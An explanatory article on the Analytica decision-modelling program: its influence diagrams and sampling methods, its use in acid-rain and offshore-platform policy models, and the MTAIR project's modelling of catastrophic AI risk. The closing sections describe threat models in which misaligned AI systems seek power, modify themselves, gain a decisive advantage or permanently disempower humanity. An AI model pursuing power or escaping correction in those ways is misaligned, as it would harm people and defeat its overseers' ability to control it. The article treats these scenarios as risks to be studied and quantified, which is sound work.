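# Analytica: influence-diagram and Monte Carlo software in AI risk modelling

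## What is Analytica, and how does it calculate with uncertainty?

Analytica is a Windows program, developed and sold by Lumina Decision Systems, for building quantitative models of decisions. The user draws a diagram of the available choices, the uncertain quantities relevant to them, and the outcome at stake. Each node in the diagram is defined by a number, a formula, a table or a probability distribution, and the program uses random sampling to calculate the resulting uncertainty in the outcome. Analysts have applied Analytica to energy, health and environmental policy, and between 2021 and 2023 a project called Modeling Transformative AI Risks (MTAIR) used it to map arguments about catastrophic risk from AI.

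Analytica grew out of Max Henrion's doctoral work at Carnegie Mellon University around 1980. According to Lumina, in Analytica's *Our story*, Henrion had studied physics, where a measurement without an error estimate counts as incomplete, and found that the cost-benefit studies behind important decisions almost never mentioned uncertainty. Henrion's thesis, *The Value of Knowing How Little You Know* (1982), quantified what an analyst gains by admitting uncertainty. Henrion also wrote a modelling program, Demos (for "decision modeling system"), and continued the work as a professor at Carnegie Mellon with a colleague, Granger Morgan. In *A Computer Aid for Risk and Other Policy Analysis*, Henrion and Morgan (1985) argued that such software could raise the general standard of risk analysis. They published their book *Uncertainty* in 1990. In 1991 Henrion and Brian Arnold, who had worked on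 the same research, founded Lumina, which rebuilt Demos as Analytica under licence from the university.

Morgan and Henrion (1990) explain the design in *Analytica*, the book's tenth chapter, which they updated for the 1998 reprint. They list eight objectives for a modelling tool, only one of which mentions uncertainty. The rest concern communication, documentation, auditing and teamwork. They complained that policy models tended to be black boxes, with the model in a spreadsheet, its documentation in a word processor and its conclusions in a slide deck, often prepared by different people at different times. Morgan and Henrion designed the software, and Henrion's company sells it, so the chapter's praise is not independent. Its account of how the program computes is easier to trust, since any user can check it.

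### The parts of a model

Morgan and Henrion teach the notation with the example of a factory that emits a possibly toxic chemical, TXC. The factory can pay to cut its emissions, which reduces deaths downwind. Each kind of node has its own shape.

| Node | Shape | What it holds | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decision | Rectangle | A quantity the decision maker sets | Emissions reduction |
| Chance | Oval | An uncertain quantity with a probability distribution | Control cost factor |
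| Deterministic | Rounded rectangle, thin outline | A fixed value, or a formula that uses other nodes | Health damage |
| Objective | Hexagon | The quantity to minimise or maximise | Total cost |
| Index | Parallelogram | A named dimension of a table | Year, region |
| Module | Rounded rectangle, thick outline | A further diagram | A group of related health variables |

"Deterministic" describes the variable's formula, but the result can still be uncertain. Health damage, for example, is calculated exactly from its inputs, so if they are uncertain, the damage is too. Perhaps to avoid this confusion, Lumina now calls the class "general variable" in Analytica's *Classes of variables and other objects*, and recommends it to users who don't yet know what kind of variable they want.

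One suggested way to build a diagram is to place the decision on the left and the objective on the right, then fill in what lies between. For each proposed factor, the analyst asks whether it could change how the decision affects the objective. If it could not, the analyst leaves it out, however interesting it may be. When the page gets crowded, the user can drag related nodes into a module, which can also contain other modules. Each module appears as a single node and opens on a click.

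Each node also has a card listing its units, description, formula, inputs and outputs, and a reference for where the number came from. The program keeps the diagram consistent with the formulas. Drawing an arrow from one variable to another adds the first to the second's list of inputs, and typing a variable's name into a formula makes the arrow appear. A reviewer can therefore rely on the diagram to show which quantities enter which calculation, but not whether the formulas use them sensibly.

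### What an arrow means

An arrow into a deterministic node or the objective means that the node's formula uses the variable at the arrow's tail. An arrow into a chance node means that the node's probability distribution depends on that variable. An arrow into a decision means that the decision maker will know the variable's value when making the decision.

An influence expresses what someone knows or believes and need not be causal, so a diagram can link a disease, its symptoms and a test result in whichever direction suits the available evidence. Morgan and Henrion still advise asking experts about causes when drawing a diagram, because people find questions about causes easier to answer.

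Leaving out an arrow is a stronger claim than drawing one, because an arrow only allows for dependence, and the formula behind it may still make the effect negligible. A missing arrow means the modeller has assumed conditional independence, so that once the values of the nodes that do point into a variable are known, the unconnected node gives no further information about it. For example, if a diagram runs from emissions to concentration to exposure to health damage, with no arrow straight from emissions to damage, the modeller has claimed that emissions harm people only through exposure to TXC. That claim would be false if the filters that removed TXC gave off some other irritant. Missing arrows are easy to overlook, so anyone checking such a model should examine them carefully.

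A conventional influence diagram cannot contain a loop, because a variable that influenced itself might leave the model with no coherent joint probability distribution. Analytica allows a loop if at least one of its arrows has a time lag, and it draws lagged arrows as dashed lines. In the chapter's marketing example, product awareness, sales volume and the number of customers all influence one another, but awareness at time T affects sales only at time T+1. Each value therefore depends only on values from earlier periods, never on itself. If the inputs are uncertain, the model produces a spread of possible trajectories.

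People used to system dynamics, the older tradition of feedback modelling, may misread these diagrams at first, because the arrows in their own diagrams stand for physical flows of money, water or people. The adjustment seems manageable. *Analytica 4.1* (2008), a review for the operations research society INFORMS by a consultant who had used the program for 12 years, shows a classic system dynamics model of a sales force rebuilt in Analytica without stocks or flows.

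### Calculating with samples

Analytica can evaluate a model in two ways. To calculate the "mid" value, it sets each uncertain input to its median and evaluates the formulas once, which is quick and useful for finding mistakes in a large model. To calculate the probabilistic value, it draws many values from each distribution and evaluates the formulas once per draw. *Probabilistic calculation*, a page in Lumina's online Analytica manual, illustrates the second method with two normal distributions, their sum, and a sample size of six.

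| Run | A := Normal(10, 2) | B := Normal(5, 1) | C := A + B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10.74 | 5.09 | 15.83 |
| 2 | 13.20 | 4.94 | 18.13 |
| 3 | 9.09 | 4.65 | 13.75 |
| 4 | 11.44 | 6.60 | 18.04 |
| 5 | 9.52 | 5.24 | 14.76 |
| 6 | 13.03 | 6.96 | 19.99 |

Each value of C is the sum of the two numbers to its left, apart from rounding. Run is an index that numbers the draws, and Analytica stores an uncertain quantity only as a list of values along that index. It computes the mean, percentiles and density curve from the list when the user asks for them. The method needs no algebra of probability distributions, so it works for almost any formula a user can write.

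Six draws are far too few. C should average 15, but these values average 16.75, mostly because two of the six draws for A were above 13, where only about 7% of A's distribution lies. In plain Monte Carlo simulation, where every draw is independent, such clumps average out slowly. The error is inversely proportional to the square root of the sample size, so halving it takes four times as many draws.

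Latin hypercube sampling prevents the clumping within each variable. It cuts a distribution into m slices of equal probability and takes one value from each. In the version that Analytica uses by default, that value is the middle of the slice in probability terms, so that the i-th point x satisfies

P(X ≤ x) = (i − 0.5)/m, for i = 1, 2, …, m.

Morgan and Henrion call this midpoint Latin hypercube sampling, and Lumina calls it "median" in Analytica's *Monte Carlo and probabilistic simulation*. For A with six slices, the points are about 7.2, 8.7, 9.6, 10.4, 11.3 and 12.8, and average exactly 10. The program then shuffles each variable's points separately. Without the shuffle, the lowest value of A would always be paired with the lowest value of B, and two quantities that the user had declared independent would rise and fall together.

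The method spreads points evenly along each variable separately but not across combinations of variables, so its advantage fades as the number of uncertain inputs grows. Lumina's manual is inconsistent about how quickly this happens. On one page, the benefit may vanish at about five inputs of similar weight, while Analytica's *SampleType* mentions measurably better results in real models with as many as 40. The method can also, in rare cases, misrepresent a periodic function. If the period is close to the width of a slice, neighbouring draws fall at nearly the same point of the wave. Analytica offers plain Monte Carlo and other methods for such cases. One of them, Sobol sampling, coordinates the points across several variables at once and has a stronger theoretical guarantee, but Lumina's chief technology officer, Lonnie Chrisman, found it no great improvement at realistic sample sizes.

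### Formulas that gain a dimension

Most models need tables as well as single numbers, such as costs by year, deaths by region, or estimates by expert. Adding a dimension means copying formulas into more cells in a spreadsheet, or writing another loop in most programming languages. Analytica automatically applies a formula across every index its inputs have, a feature Lumina has trademarked as Intelligent Arrays.

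Lumina's example in Analytica's *Indexes and arrays* is the yearly fuel cost of a car:

Fuel_cost := Fuel_price * Miles_per_year / Miles_per_gallon

A simple Analytica model might calculate the annual fuel cost of two cars, an SUV that gets 23 miles per gallon and a compact that gets 30, each driven 10,000 miles a year with fuel at $3 a gallon. Miles per gallon is a table indexed by car type, so the result is also a table, with values of $1,304 for the SUV and $1,000 for the compact. To make the fuel price rise by 8% a year from 2008 to 2012, the user changes the definition of the price, which gains the index Year, and leaves the fuel-cost formula alone. The result becomes a table of two cars by five years, in which the SUV costs $1,775 to fuel in 2012 and the compact $1,360. If the user then replaces the 10,000 miles with a list of 5,000, 10,000 and 15,000, the table gains a third dimension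 and has 30 cells, again with no change to the formula.

Analytica does this by giving a result every index that any of its inputs has, and by treating a quantity without a given index as constant along it. A formula needs to name an index only when it operates on that index specifically, such as when summing over years. The program finds dimensions by name, so the user never has to remember which is the row and which is the column.

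Analytica uses the same tables to handle uncertainty, by treating Run as another index. If the user replaces the 8% growth rate with a probability distribution, the fuel-cost table gains Run as a fourth dimension, and the user again doesn't have to rewrite anything downstream. With 1,000 draws, the table's 30 cells become 30,000 numbers. The reviewer for INFORMS warned that results with more than three indexes, or with very long ones, could exhaust an ordinary computer's memory, and that working around the problem was "tiresome at times". Memory is cheaper than it was in 2008, but each added index still multiplies the number of values. The reviewer also warned that modellers add too much detail when adding it takes so little effort. Morgan and Henrion concede that a careless analyst can use such software to produce "spectacular garbage of extraordinary complexity".

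### The TXC example and the value of including uncertainty

The TXC model shows why it is worth using distributions, even though a best guess for each input would be simpler. The decision in the model is what fraction of emissions to remove. Removing a larger fraction costs more but reduces the number of deaths. The model converts deaths into money using a "value of a life", the amount society thinks worth spending to prevent one statistical death. The objective is to minimise the sum of the control cost and the monetary value of the deaths.

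With every input at its median, the best reduction is about 0.3. When the same formulas use full distributions, the reduction that minimises the expected total cost is about 0.7.

The gap arises because a long upper tail raises the mean but not the median. At low reductions, the total cost depends mainly on how many people TXC kills, which is very uncertain. The base concentration of TXC, for example, has a lognormal distribution, with a long tail of high values. A lognormal quantity with a geometric standard deviation of 3 (about an even chance of being off by a factor of two or more) has a mean 83% higher than its median. The small chance of very many deaths therefore has little effect on the calculation with medians, but it greatly increases the expected cost and makes stricter control worth paying for.

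Henrion's measure for the difference is the expected value of including uncertainty, or EVIU. Write L(d, x) for the loss from decision d when the uncertain inputs turn out to be x. Someone who ignores uncertainty picks the decision d₀ that minimises L(d, x) with x at its median. Someone who includes it picks the decision d* that minimises the expected loss E[L(d, x)]. Then

EVIU = E[L(d₀, x)] − E[L(d*, x)].

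The formula evaluates both decisions against the full distributions, so the EVIU can never be negative. Lumina supplies a function that computes it in the library accompanying Analytica's *Expected value of information*, with the TXC model as one of the worked examples. The same library computes the better-known expected value of perfect information, which is what a decision maker would gain on average by learning the true value of x before choosing. The EVIU is instead the expected loss from ignoring the uncertainty when choosing.

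Henrion's *Catching a plane example and EVIU* illustrates the expected value of including uncertainty (EVIU) with the choice of when to leave home for a flight. Planning with median travel times means leaving 80 minutes before departure and missing the plane about half the time. Planning with distributions means leaving around 110 minutes before. In another version of the model, the median journey takes 100 minutes and a missed flight counts as roughly 400 minutes lost. Leaving 100 minutes ahead then has an expected loss of 314 minutes, compared with 151 for leaving 140 minutes ahead, so the EVIU is about 163 minutes.

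Both examples come from the inventor of the measure, and each has a feature that makes the EVIU large, a skewed distribution in one and a sudden jump in loss in the other. Many decisions have neither. If the loss is a linear function of the uncertain inputs and the analyst uses means instead of medians, ignoring uncertainty doesn't change the decision and the EVIU is zero. The TXC result shows that ignoring uncertainty can reverse a recommendation, but not how often that happens.

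### Which uncertainties matter

Analytica uses importance analysis to find which inputs make a result's distribution wide. For each chance variable, the program ranks the sampled values from lowest to highest, does the same for the result, and calculates the correlation between the two sets of ranks. The absolute value of that correlation is the input's importance. Because the calculation uses only ranks, a few extreme samples cannot dominate it. Because all the inputs vary at once, it also allows for interactions that testing one input at a time would miss.

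In the TXC model, the ranking depends on how much TXC the factory removes. When it removes little, the health damage factor matters most. At a reduction of 0.7, few people face much exposure, and the control cost factor accounts for most of the remaining uncertainty. Morgan and Henrion conclude that further research should probably go into control costs, whereas an analysis of only small reductions would have favoured toxicology research.

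Importance scores are estimates from a random sample. Lumina cautions in Analytica's *Importance analysis* that with 100 draws, a score of 0.1 may be indistinguishable from zero, though 0.5 can safely be treated as different from zero. Rank correlation also detects only relationships that run broadly in one direction. Lumina's reference page on the function gives the example of y = x², with x ranging evenly from −a to a, where x determines y completely but the expected rank correlation is zero. An input can also account for most of the spread in the result without ever changing which decision is best, in which case learning more about it has no value to the decision maker. The value-of-information functions test for that directly, but they require many more runs of the model.

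### Shared causes instead of correlations

The inputs so far have varied independently, but real inputs are often correlated. Analytica lets the user specify a rank correlation between two uncertain quantities, as the common spreadsheet add-ins do. The analyst can estimate the correlation from data if there are any. When the numbers come from expert judgement, Morgan and Henrion advise against asking experts for correlations unless there is no alternative.

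Experiments suggest that people are bad at expressing what they know in that form, and the task quickly gets harder as the model grows. Ten quantities form 45 pairs, and each pair needs a number. The numbers must also be consistent. If x and y have a correlation of 0.9, and so do y and z, then the correlation between x and z cannot be lower than 0.62. Few experts could state this limit unprompted, and no distribution can match a set of guesses that breaks such a limit.

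The authors prefer to ask why two quantities move together and put the reason into the model. In their example, a new product's development cost and time to market are both uncertain, and both depend on how long the product takes to develop, so the modeller adds development time as a chance variable. Development cost becomes the monthly cost multiplied by the development time, and time to market becomes the development time plus the time needed to turn the result into something saleable. Each run uses the same draw for development time in both formulas, so a slow project has both a high cost and a late launch. The simulation therefore produces the correlation, and nobody has to guess it.

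The expert now has to estimate only a duration, which is far more familiar, and the diagram shows readers why the two results are linked. This works only if the modeller thinks of the shared cause. Otherwise, the diagram will not connect the two quantities, and the program will treat them as independent.

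## Which policy models have been built with Analytica, and did it help?

Analysts have used Analytica to build two well-documented models of environmental policy. One estimated the effects of acid rain controls in North America, and the other compared ways of disposing of California's offshore oil platforms. Lumina staff worked on both models and wrote or co-wrote the main accounts of them, so any outside evidence is important.

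### A model with more than 30 authors

The Tracking and Analysis Framework (TAF) compared the costs and benefits of cutting pollution from power plants. A team built it in the mid-1990s for the National Acid Precipitation Assessment Program, mainly to assess the US Clean Air Act Amendments of 1990. For each policy, TAF projected emissions of sulphur and nitrogen oxides over 30 years, then estimated their effects on health, soils, lakes and visibility. It converted the benefits into dollars, partly from surveys of what people would pay for them, and compared the total with the cost of the controls.

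Morgan and Henrion put its size at 190 modules and more than 1,500 variables, arranged in six levels. Some modules were simplified stand-ins for much larger scientific models. To find out how much sulphur dioxide reaches each state, for example, TAF did not simulate the weather. It used a table, fitted to the results of a detailed atmospheric model, of how much each of 60 source regions contributes to the concentration in each receiving state. If E(s) is the emissions from source s and M(s, r) is the table's entry for source s and receiving state r, the concentration in r is

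C(r) = Σₛ E(s) × M(s, r).

In Analytica this takes a single formula, even in a fuller version that also covers four pollutants, several years and two policies.

More than 30 people at 10 organisations built TAF over two years, meeting in person about three times a year. Each team owned one or more modules and agreed with the others on an interface, which listed the input and output variables and their indexes. A team could change anything inside its module, such as the chemistry of lakes, without telling the others. Shared indexes, such as the source regions, sat in a public library, and a team needed the consent of every other team that used one to change it. The teams first built and connected crude versions of all the modules, then added detail in two further rounds, renegotiating the interfaces each time.

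*Tracking and Analysis Framework (TAF) Model Documentation and User's Guide* (Bloyd, Camp and colleagues, 1996) corroborates the collaboration, with 23 authors from seven organisations, including two national laboratories and the research institute Resources for the Future. How much the software contributed to the project's success is less clear. Morgan and Henrion attribute it partly to Analytica's modules and partly to working methods borrowed from software engineering, which would help a team using any tool.

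TAF also stayed in use for at least a few years. Shannon (2000) used it in *Examining emissions policy issues with an integrated assessment model* to compare cuts in nitrogen oxides from cars with cuts from power plants, and to examine how emissions trading changes the effects of sulphur cuts. However, Shannon was one of TAF's authors, and neither Shannon nor Morgan and Henrion name a policy decision that the model changed.

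### What to do with 27 oil platforms

There is a much stronger case that the oil platform model, known as Rigs-to-Reefs, influenced a decision. Southern California had 27 offshore platforms nearing the end of their working lives, and the leases required their owners to remove them completely. Complete removal would cost more than $1 billion and destroy the rich marine life on the platforms' supports. At the request of a state agency, the non-profit California Ocean Science Trust commissioned a study from a team led by Brock Bernstein, an independent consultant. The team included Henrion and a colleague from Lumina, who built a model called PLATFORM in Analytica.

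*A Multi-Attribute Decision Analysis for Decommissioning Offshore Oil and Gas Platforms* (Henrion, Bernstein and Swamy, 2015) describes how the team narrowed the options. The team considered turning the platforms into wind farms, fish farms, gas terminals and hotels, but left these uses out of the model as impractical. The two main options left were to remove each platform completely or to cut it off 85 feet below the surface and leave the rest as an artificial reef. The team then compared the options on everything stakeholders said they cared about.

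| Objective | How the team assessed it | Better option |
|---|---|---|
| Cost | Dollars, from federal estimates | Partial removal |
| Fish production | Kilograms per year, where data existed | Partial removal |
| Air quality | Tons emitted for the largest platform, judgement for the rest | Partial removal |
| Water quality | Judgement | Partial removal |
| Marine mammals | Judgement | Partial removal |
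| Seabed | Judgement | Partial removal |
| Marine birds | Judgement | No difference |
| Ocean access | Area open to each group of users | Complete removal, slightly |
| Strict compliance with the leases | Met or not met | Complete removal |

(The authors speak of eight objectives, but their own list has nine. Birds make no difference to the choice.)

PLATFORM scores each option from 0 to 1 on every objective, multiplies each score by a weight, and adds up the results. The weights are "swing weights", which depend on the range of outcomes at stake, because whether money matters more than sea lions is only well defined for specific amounts of each. Users choose the objective they would most want to move from its worst outcome to its best, and that objective gets a weight of 100. If they choose cost, the swing is from $250 million to zero. A user who thinks sparing marine mammals the worst outcome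 is worth a fifth as much as saving the $250 million gives mammals a weight of 20.

Strict compliance is all or nothing. In the authors' example, complete removal scores 1 and partial removal scores 0, so the comparison comes down to a simple inequality. Write wᵢ for the weight on each of the other objectives, and pᵢ and cᵢ for the scores of partial and complete removal. Partial removal wins if

Σ wᵢ (pᵢ − cᵢ) > w(compliance).

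The left side is the total advantage of partial removal on everything except compliance. It is larger for deep platforms because removing them costs more and does more damage. As users raise the weight on compliance from 0 to 100, the result switches to complete removal first for the shallow platforms and last for the deepest. For Harmony, the deepest, compliance was the only weight that could reverse the result on its own.

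Probability distributions mattered much less here than in the TXC example. The team gave removal costs a lognormal distribution, using data from 40 earlier projects whose costs had overrun by about 12% on average. Varying the cost difference from its 10th to its 90th percentile changed the comparison less than varying almost any of the weights did. Henrion and colleagues conclude that disagreement about values mattered far more than uncertainty about facts.

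That conclusion is probably right about cost, but it is less certain as a general claim. The analysts varied each weight over its entire range but varied cost over only the middle 80% of its distribution, which makes the weights look more influential by comparison. Cost was also the only factual uncertainty they compared with the weights. They used strict compliance as a proxy for several things they could not quantify, including long-term pollution and harm to the ecosystem from leaving debris behind. These are partly questions of fact. A stakeholder who expected serious pollution could express that only by raising the weight on compliance, so a factual disagreement would appear in the model as a difference in values.

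### Near consensus, and a law without a reef

Lumina's *Risk & uncertainty* says in a list of applications that the Rigs-to-Reefs model "led to consensus". *A Model-based Approach to AI Existential Risk*, an MTAIR article that cites the project as a precedent, says 20 out of 22 organisations backed the same plan after decades of deadlock. Neither number appears in the published decision analysis, Henrion's magazine article about it or Lumina's case study. Henrion and colleagues report only a "near consensus", which they inferred from discussions with stakeholders, and give no count of who supported what before and after seeing the model.

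The agreement came about because partial removal was cheaper and better for most of the environmental objectives, so oil companies and many conservationists could support it for different reasons. It would save about $500 million, and a proposal to put more than half of the savings into an ocean conservation fund won over more environmentalists. *Rigs to reefs a win-win for stakeholders* (Henrion, 2015) reports that an oil company and the Sportfishing Conservancy ran the model themselves, while others discussed its results at workshops.

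The remaining opponents, local environmental groups, argued that letting companies off the full cost of cleaning up would encourage them to drill elsewhere, an effect that PLATFORM does not estimate. Hecht (2010), a legal commentator, reports that opponents also doubted the environmental benefits and worried about the long-term effects of leaving such large structures in the sea.

California's legislature took up the plan in bill AB 2503, which lets an owner apply to remove a platform partially if the state finds a net environmental benefit. The owner must give the state 55% of the savings before 2017, 65% from 2017 to 2023, and 80% after that. The Office of Senate Floor Analyses' *AB 2503* (2010) lists seven supporters, including the Nature Conservancy and the Monterey Bay Aquarium, and two opponents, the Sierra Club California and the Environmental Defense Center. The opponents may be the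 missing two of the 22, but the list names only nine organisations. At least two of the seven supporters, Ocean Conservancy and United Anglers, had also supported the study, as had Chevron, according to Lumina's *Controversy to consensus*.

The Assembly approved the final version by 68 votes to 2, as LegiScan's *CA AB2503* (2010) records, and it became law on 30 September 2010. The study had some influence on the bill, which the Ocean Science Trust says "was altered to reflect some of the study's major findings", especially on cost savings and the marine environment. The trust was Lumina's client, but it is still a better source than Lumina, and it does not go so far as to claim that the model produced the law. The bill already concerned artificial reefs when its sponsor introduced it in February 2010, as the California Legislature's *AB 2503* (2010) shows, and the Gulf of Mexico had many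 such reefs by then.

The project won a 2014 decision analysis award, judged on impact as well as quality, according to INFORMS's *Lumina, Chevron earn DA honors* (2015). Henrion expected the first platforms to come down within about a year. They did not, and no California platform appears to have become a reef since under the state's law, AB 2503. *Decommissioning 101*, written around 2022 by Coastkeeper, an environmental group that supports reefs, reports that the state never implemented the law. It blames unrealistic deadlines and liability terms that the oil companies would not accept, although the Analytica study had concluded that liability was manageable. Coastkeeper adds that the large companies have mostly sold their platforms to smaller companies that could not afford even a partial removal. If so, there may be no savings to share.

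More obstacles have appeared since the law passed. The Log's *Decommissioning California's oil platforms* reports that the state has no working artificial reef programme and no plan for managing the reefs. In December 2023 the federal regulator recommended completely removing all 23 platforms in federal waters, according to the Montecito Journal's *Oil Platforms' Removal?*. Only the other four of the 27 platforms are in state waters.

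Decommissioning is still at an early stage. Santa Barbara County approved a contract for an environmental review of one company's plans in June 2026 (Magnoli, 2026, *County OKs EIR Contract for Freeport-McMoRan Oil Facilities Decommissioning*). Some oil production has even resumed. The Santa Ynez Unit, which includes Platform Harmony, restarted in March after 11 years of inactivity (Bendell, 2026, *An update on Sable Offshore developments*).

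None of this makes the decision analysis wrong about which option was better, because PLATFORM was built to compare outcomes, not to predict whether owners would apply. But anyone citing Rigs-to-Reefs as a success should say that it helped shape a law that has so far changed little at sea.

### Shorter models and faster runs

Morgan and Henrion also offer evidence for the software from three cases in which someone rewrote an existing model in Analytica or its predecessor, Demos.

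| Original model | Size before | Size after | Other reported result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Acid deposition, in FORTRAN | 1,640 lines | 111 lines of Demos | No need for loops or subscripts |
| Telecommunications business plan, in Excel | 65 worksheets, 2.3 megabytes | 210 kilobytes | Several serious errors found in the original |
| Radiation doses downstream of a nuclear plant, in Excel | 39 workbooks, 9 megabytes | About 100 kilobytes | 500 samples in 1 hour instead of more than 5 |

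The reductions in size are believable because the radiation model covered several radionuclides, organs and sites over 45 years. The spreadsheet needed separate formulas for the combinations, while one formula could cover them all with Intelligent Arrays. The modeller, who had never used Analytica before, finished in two weeks and valued the simpler structure, which made the model easier to check, more than the speed. Still, any language that operates on whole arrays would remove many of the same loops and copied cells, so the comparison shows the weakness of FORTRAN and spreadsheets for this kind of work more than a unique strength of Analytica. The running times date from the 1990s and are a poor guide to current software.

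The errors in the telecommunications model are weaker evidence. They would have made its results "extremely misleading", and the whole conversion cost less than the company had budgeted for an outside audit. But rewriting a model forces someone to read every formula and compare two sets of results, which tends to expose mistakes whatever the new language is. A fairer test, which nobody ran for any of the three models, would have had a second team rebuild the spreadsheet as another spreadsheet and count the errors it found. The maker also chose the cases, and would probably have left out a conversion that went badly.

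### Do the diagrams help people understand a model?

Charles Wiecha, a researcher at Carnegie Mellon, studied this question with Henrion in the 1980s. Demos originally presented models as text, and early tests were disappointing. Reviewers got lost in models only a few screens long and often printed the whole model to see how it fitted together. Wiecha and Henrion responded with Demaps, a version with diagrams and nested submodels much like those in Analytica today.

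In *An Empirical Study of Strategies for Understanding Quantitative Decision Models*, Wiecha and Henrion (1987) tested Demaps on faculty members and postdoctoral researchers with experience of large policy models. After some training, each participant saw two versions of a model of car safety policy side by side and had to choose between no seatbelts, a law requiring their use, and a combination of belts and airbags. The participants thought aloud while three cameras recorded their faces, the screen and their notes. Wiecha and Henrion then classified every phrase by what the participant was doing, such as reading a definition or testing an assumption.

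The results cover four people and eight sessions. In five sessions the participants studied both versions before experimenting with them. In the other three they started experimenting early and read the documentation when a result surprised them. This sometimes led to several wrong guesses in a row. All four spent more than half their time on sensitivity analysis. On average, they had already criticised 83% of the variables they chose to test, so Wiecha and Henrion suggested letting reviewers attach their criticisms to a model for others to read.

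Wiecha and Henrion concluded that Demaps "appears to successfully cure" the disorientation, and that people could learn it in about an hour. The study cannot establish the first claim. It had no control group doing the same task with text alone or with a spreadsheet, and the participants were experts, although the diagrams are supposed to help outsiders too. Wiecha and Henrion presented the study as exploratory, meant to suggest hypotheses for later testing.

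A fifth participant gave up, saying the model did not contain enough information about its assumptions, and the researchers left that session out of the analysis. Three of the other four also wanted more detail, such as how experts had estimated seatbelt use. The diagram could show them which estimates fed into a result, but they had no way to judge whether those estimates were any good.

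## What did the MTAIR project do with Analytica?

The Modeling Transformative AI Risks (MTAIR) project used Analytica twice. In 2021 and 2022 its members drew a large map of the arguments about catastrophic risk from AI, leaving the probabilities for later. In 2023 two of them worked with Lumina on a much smaller model that calculates a probability.

### A map of disagreements

In August 2019, Ben Cottier and Rohin Shah published a diagram of disputed hypotheses about AI alignment, the problem of getting an AI system to do what the people in charge of it intend. Shah was then a doctoral student at the Center for Human-Compatible AI (CHAI), which announced the publication in *Rohin Shah Publishes “Clarifying Some Key Hypotheses in AI Alignment”* (2019). The MTAIR team wanted to add more hypotheses and newer research, and to turn the informal diagram into a model that could hold probabilities.

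Daniel Eth, David Manheim and Aryeh Englander led the project. The Johns Hopkins University Applied Physics Laboratory, Englander's employer, paid for the first year. The Long-Term Future Fund, a grantmaker in the effective altruism movement, supported other members afterwards. Seven people wrote the final account, *Modeling Transformative AI Risks (MTAIR) Project* (Clarke, Cottier and colleagues, 2022).

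The left side of the map holds the inputs, such as progress in hardware and neuroscience, and analogies such as what human evolution suggests about how hard it is to produce intelligence. These lead to modules on how people might build high-level machine intelligence (HLMI), meaning AI that can do nearly all the intellectual work people are paid for. Other modules cover whether its abilities would then jump or grow gradually, and whether training might produce a system with goals of its own. Safety research, along the top, affects whether HLMI is aligned from the start and whether people could correct it later if it isn't. The bottom right shows two kinds of disaster. In one, a misaligned system or group of systems gains a decisive advantage over the rest of the world. In the other, people gradually lose control without anyone seizing power.

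The map is meant to help people find their cruxes, the disputed claims whose answers would change their conclusions. One chain starts with whether high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) will be an agent that plans and pursues goals. If so, it is more likely to try to modify itself or design a successor. Whether it could succeed is a separate dispute, and both answers affect the chance of a very fast rise in its abilities. A fast rise leaves people less time to notice and correct mistakes, making catastrophe more likely. Two people who disagree about catastrophe can follow the chain to find which claims they disagree on.

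As in other influence diagrams, the arrows show inference and need not be causal. For example, Analytica's *Could humans lose control over advanced AI?* reproduces a diagram in which recent progress in machine learning supports the claim that further improvements in intelligence are easy. The progress is evidence that they are easy, but didn't make them so. This suits a debate that relies largely on evidence and analogy, but it is awkward for the project's other aim of helping funders choose between research agendas. A funder needs to know what effect paying for the research would have, whereas news that an agenda has succeeded might lower someone's estimate of the risk partly because it suggests the problem was never very hard.

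The project planned to get probabilities from experts and use Monte Carlo simulation to propagate them through the map. *Elicitation for Modeling Transformative AI Risks* (Manheim, 2021), the last of eight posts in the sequence *Modeling Transformative AI Risk (MTAIR)* (Manheim, 2021), explains that this had not happened yet because experts who estimate when HLMI will arrive may each mean something different by the term. Manheim and two colleagues therefore began with pile sorting, a method from anthropology in which people group cards, here labelled with AI safety terms, and explain their choices aloud. They had tried it only within the team and had not found a way to summarise the results other than in long qualitative discussions.

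Since then, the team does not appear to have published any results from outside experts or a version of the whole map with probabilities. Sammy Martin, one of the seven authors, had left by 2024, when Martin's forum profile read "formerly of the MTAIR project".

### Six probabilities multiplied together

The argument that was eventually quantified came from outside the project. According to Analytica, Englander continued the quantitative work with Lumina's Lonnie Chrisman and Max Henrion. In 2023, Martin, Chrisman and Englander published a model with the article *A Model-based Approach to AI Existential Risk*. They write that Analytica strongly meets all of their criteria for modelling software and is "fun to use", but Chrisman has a commercial interest in the software because Lumina sells it.

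They started from *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (Carlsmith, 2021), written for Open Philanthropy, a large funder of AI safety research. Carlsmith considers "APS" systems, which have advanced capabilities, make plans, and understand strategically what power over people would let them do. The argument has six premises about the period up to 2070. Each premise's probability assumes that the earlier premises are true, so multiplying the six probabilities gives the probability that all the premises are true.

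| Premise | Probability | Running product |
|---|---|---|
| Building APS systems becomes possible and affordable | 65% | 65% |
| There are strong incentives to build and deploy them | 80% | 52% |
| Aligned ones are much harder to build than misaligned ones that still look attractive to deploy | 40% | 20.8% |
| Some deployed systems seek power in ways that do great damage (over $1 trillion, say) | 65% | 13.5% |
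| This grows until it permanently disempowers nearly all of humanity | 40% | 5.4% |
| The disempowerment is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 5.1% |

Carlsmith called the 5% "highly-unstable", and had raised it to more than 10% by May 2022.

The Analytica version lets users replace the six values with their own, or with those of the reviewers whom Open Philanthropy asked to assess Carlsmith's report. It also lets them add meta-uncertainty, by replacing each probability with a distribution over the probabilities that different people might give. The model uses a logit-normal distribution, which means that the log-odds of the estimate p are normally distributed:

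ln(p / (1 − p)) ~ Normal(μ, σ²).

Here μ is the log-odds of the chosen central estimate, and σ² is the variance of the reviewers' log-odds for that premise. Working in log-odds keeps every draw between 0 and 1. (In the 2021 posts, "meta-uncertainties" had a broader meaning, which included the general unreliability of long-term forecasts and the chance that the model's structure was wrong.)

The article contains several headline figures that look inconsistent until they are matched with their settings.

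| Central estimates | Meta-uncertainty | Probability of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|
| Example values on the opening screen | None | 0.37% |
| Carlsmith's | None | About 5% |
| Each reviewer's own | None | Median of 9.15% |
| Median of all reviewers | Reviewers' spread | 10% chance of exceeding 17%, 5% chance of exceeding 27% |
| Median of the "selected" reviewers, whom the article does not list | Reviewers' spread | 50% chance of being below 1%, 10% chance of exceeding 15% |
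| Carlsmith's | Raised to the right-hand edge of the graph | Median of about 0.75% |

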